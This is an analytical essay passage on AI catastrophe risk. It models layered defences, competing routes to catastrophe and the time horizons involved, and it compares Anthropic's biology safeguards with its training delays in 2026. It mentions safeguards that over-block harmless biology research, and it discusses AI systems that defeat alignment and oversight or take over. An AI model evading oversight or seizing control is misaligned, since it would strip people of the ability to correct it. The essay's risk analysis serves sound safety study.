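To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. By "destruction" they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy at some point in the next few thousand years. The result is 66% if every layer has a 10% chance of working, 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if every layer has a 90% chance. They think 0.01% is unreasonably optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%.

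In this model, reducing one layer's chance of failure reduces the probability of destruction by the same proportion, however reliable the other three layers are. For example, raising a layer's chance of working from 50% to 75% halves the probability of destruction, and a perfect layer would reduce it to zero.

But a layer is not the same as a blocked route. Cappelen and colleagues define the scientific barriers as ruling out both rogue AI and catastrophic misuse by terrorists. Making biological misuse impossible would block only one of those routes, and would not by itself complete any of the four layers.

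Both pictures can be true. A layer may need many things to go right, as Soares says of alignment, while humanity may need only one complete layer. Suppose there are four layers, and each depends on three things that each have an independent 50% chance of going right. The probability of destruction is then 58.6%. Guaranteeing one of the three things for a single layer lowers it to 50.2%, guaranteeing two lowers it to 33.5%, and guaranteeing all three lowers it to zero. Each added guarantee lowers the probability by about twice as much as the one before, so finishing one layer does more good than starting several.

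The layers may well fail together, though. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems and humans to compete for resources and control, which would make AI harder to align and to oversee. They allow for this by asking how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. That makes the multiplication valid but the probabilities harder to judge, because few people have a clear idea of how well they could oversee an AI system that had already defeated every attempt to align it.

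### Whether the other routes stay the same

A cause-deleted life table removes one cause of death and leaves the death rates from all other causes unchanged. But work to block one route to AI catastrophe could easily raise or lower the danger from the others.

If the routes are independent, a block lowers the total risk only if it removes more hazard than it adds elsewhere. With five routes that each have a net probability of 10%, blocking one raises the chance of survival from 59.0% to 65.6% if the other four stay the same. If the block also raised each of the other four to 12.3%, it would achieve nothing. If it lowered each of them to 8%, the chance of survival would be 71.6%, almost twice the gain from blocking the one route alone.

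Sotos gives a reason to expect helpful side effects. An AI system cannot hurt anyone unless it can act on the world, whether through weapons, laboratories, computer networks or persuasion. People can do harm with the same tools, so making it harder to produce and spread a deadly virus protects against both terrorists and a hostile superintelligence that would want to use one.

Such a defence could lower the risk even if a superintelligence eventually got around it. Sotos argues that intelligence does not create physical things instantly. A system whose plan required seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox would still have to make them, which would give people time to interfere.

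Other side effects are harmful. A company that makes its AI safer in one respect may release it sooner or more widely. Anthropic, for example, sells two versions of the same underlying Claude model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while the less restricted Mythos is available only to approved users. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced an earlier version in June, explained that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

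Wider release brings in money and users, which may help a company train more powerful models. It may also increase risks that biology safeguards do not address, such as economic disruption. But this does not show that Anthropic would have moved more slowly without the safeguards, because it might have released the model with weaker ones or earned similar sums from approved customers.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a more dramatic case, in which safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have acted in time. They also argue that safe systems do not stay safe for long, because developers use any margin of safety to build something more powerful.

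This argument works only if a disaster would probably lead to a lasting ban, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but also that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet neither is banned. No ban prompted by an accident has yet lasted anything close to the thousands of years they consider. They suggest using accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, but do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. People can build this support while still trying to prevent accidents. In their example, a narrowly averted attack on a city might be frightening enough to build that support.

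### How the answer depends on the total risk

The remaining premise is that another route would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Here is the effect of blocking one of five equally dangerous, independent routes at different levels of total risk:

| Total risk before the block | Reduction in risk | Share of the total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 20% |
| 6.25% | 1.2 points | 19% |
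| 66% | 8.2 points | 12% |
| 90% | 5.8 points | 6% |
| 99% | 1.5 points | 2% |

Blocking the route lowers the total risk only slightly at both ends of the table, but when the total risk is 1%, the block still removes almost all of the route's share of it. The argument works as intended only when the total risk is close to 100%.

Recent statements about the danger differ widely, and many include no number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI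 systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei was describing what is achievable, and Christiano how soon a takeover could happen, so neither statement is a probability of catastrophe by 2100. Still, someone who shares Amodei's optimism should reject the premise that other routes will probably lead to catastrophe, while someone as pessimistic as Soares may accept it.

However, the premise holds only if the total risk remains high after the block. In the earlier example, with misalignment at 90% and misuse at 20%, the total risk was 92%, but blocking misalignment removed most of it.

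The premise also depends on the time horizon. If the other routes together have a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, they have about a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 but a 95% chance over the next 3,000 years. Someone could therefore make the premise true by choosing a long enough horizon. But on the same assumptions, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average after the block, which is a substantial benefit.

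Forecasts of rapid AI progress, by contrast, support the argument, because they place more of the danger within any given horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, several routes could become dangerous within a few years of each other, and blocking one might not delay a catastrophe by much. But a forecast of AI capabilities does not show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

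### The same argument against worrying about superintelligence

Sotos used similar reasoning to argue that superintelligence hardly matters. Suppose $N$ people can each end civilisation, for example by engineering a plague, and each has a probability $P$ of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{N\ln(1-P)}.$$

With 3,000 such people and a one-in-a-million chance each, this time is 231 years. A superintelligence no more likely than one of them to end civilisation would shorten it by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, the time is 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

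Sotos also noted that if people already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to the risk over that period. The same arithmetic makes blocking one route look futile when the others are almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The weakness is the assumption that a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos considered a far more dangerous one, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and found it equivalent to another 50,000 people. Applying that equivalence to different numbers of people gives these results:

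| People able to end civilisation | Median time without superintelligence | Median time with superintelligence at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.7 years |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | 3.0 years |

The superintelligence is unimportant only if the danger from people is already extreme. Sotos offered 180,000 as a possible figure, based on the number of scientists who had published at least five articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Civilisation has survived more than five years since Sotos wrote. Under these assumptions, the chance of that was a little under 40%, so its survival is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. A better reason to doubt the estimate is that someone who publishes on genetics may not be able to make and spread a plague that would end civilisation.

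Sotos replied to the more dangerous case by arguing that 50,000 people with this ability are a nearer and more likely prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. That may have been a reasonable judgement in 2021, but it is a claim about the relative size of two risks, which the ceiling does not establish.

Two groups working on different dangers can also use the argument against each other. Suppose superintelligence and engineered plagues are independent, and each has a 99% chance of ending civilisation. Blocking either one alone leaves only a 1% chance of survival, so someone who works on plagues can call work on superintelligence futile, and vice versa. If both groups act on this advice, nobody blocks either danger, even though blocking both would guarantee survival.

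Sotos advises limiting how much damage anyone can do with biotechnology and other dangerous tools. This advice is more persuasive than the paper's title suggests, because it would also reduce the danger from superintelligence and so holds even if superintelligence is important.

### Biological safeguards compared with slower training

Two measures that Anthropic took in 2026 differ in how many routes to catastrophe they affect. Safeguards against biological misuse act mainly on one route, while slowing the development of the most advanced models could act on several.

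Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model underlying Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). It kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the generally released version.

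Such safeguards also block harmless research. In August, Anthropic loosened them so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The safeguards also cover only Anthropic's models. Someone who cannot get help from Fable may try another company's model, so the safeguards reduce the danger from biological misuse without blocking the route.

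The case for slowing down is that it gives people more time to deal with every route. In September, Amodei listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that prevention could keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident.

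Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how long each measure would postpone various milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
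| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

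The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought 2–3 days was a slight underestimate. The two sources roughly agree about the waiting periods, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A delay is also different from a block. If the same dangers arrive three days later and nobody uses the time, the chance of reaching 2100 hardly changes. The benefit of a delay depends on how much safer people can make AI in that time.

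To compare the measures, suppose that biological misuse has a net probability of 2%, loss of control 10% and all other AI routes together 5%, and that the three are independent. Suppose also that a year's delay would give people time to halve the hazard from every route, and that a shorter delay would allow a proportionate reduction. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Measure | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain |
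|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | |
| Safeguards that halve the hazard from biological misuse | 84.6% | 0.9 points |
| Delay of 3 days | 83.9% | 0.1 points |
| Delay of 37 days | 84.8% | 1.0 points |
| Delay of 126 days | 87.0% | 3.2 points |

On these assumptions, a delay has to last about a month to do as much good as the safeguards. A three-day delay does about a tenth as much good as the safeguards, even though it acts on every route, and a 126-day delay does almost four times as much. If biological misuse were a larger share of the danger, or if safety research went more slowly, the delay would have to be longer to match the safeguards.

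This calculation may be unfair to the six-week training delay. Anthropic gained six weeks, not three days, to improve that model's security and alignment. The decision may also influence other companies. Amodei has long argued that responsible practices spread when they help a company recruit staff and attract customers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals also slowed down, the total effect could be much larger than calculated, but if they didn't, they might overtake Anthropic.

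Ageing may be a common source of many diseases, so slowing it could reduce several dangers at once, but this helps little if the available treatment barely affects ageing. Slowing AI development raises the same difficulty. A company can add biology safeguards to its own models without anyone else's agreement, but a long slowdown needs the cooperation of competitors and probably of rival governments. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and fears that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which would make another route to catastrophe more dangerous. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

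Slower training also does little about models that people can already use, including those that have reached CB-1, so these need safeguards now. And a slowdown might never happen. In the example, a one-in-four chance of a 126-day delay would be worth slightly less than safeguards certain to halve the hazard from biological misuse.
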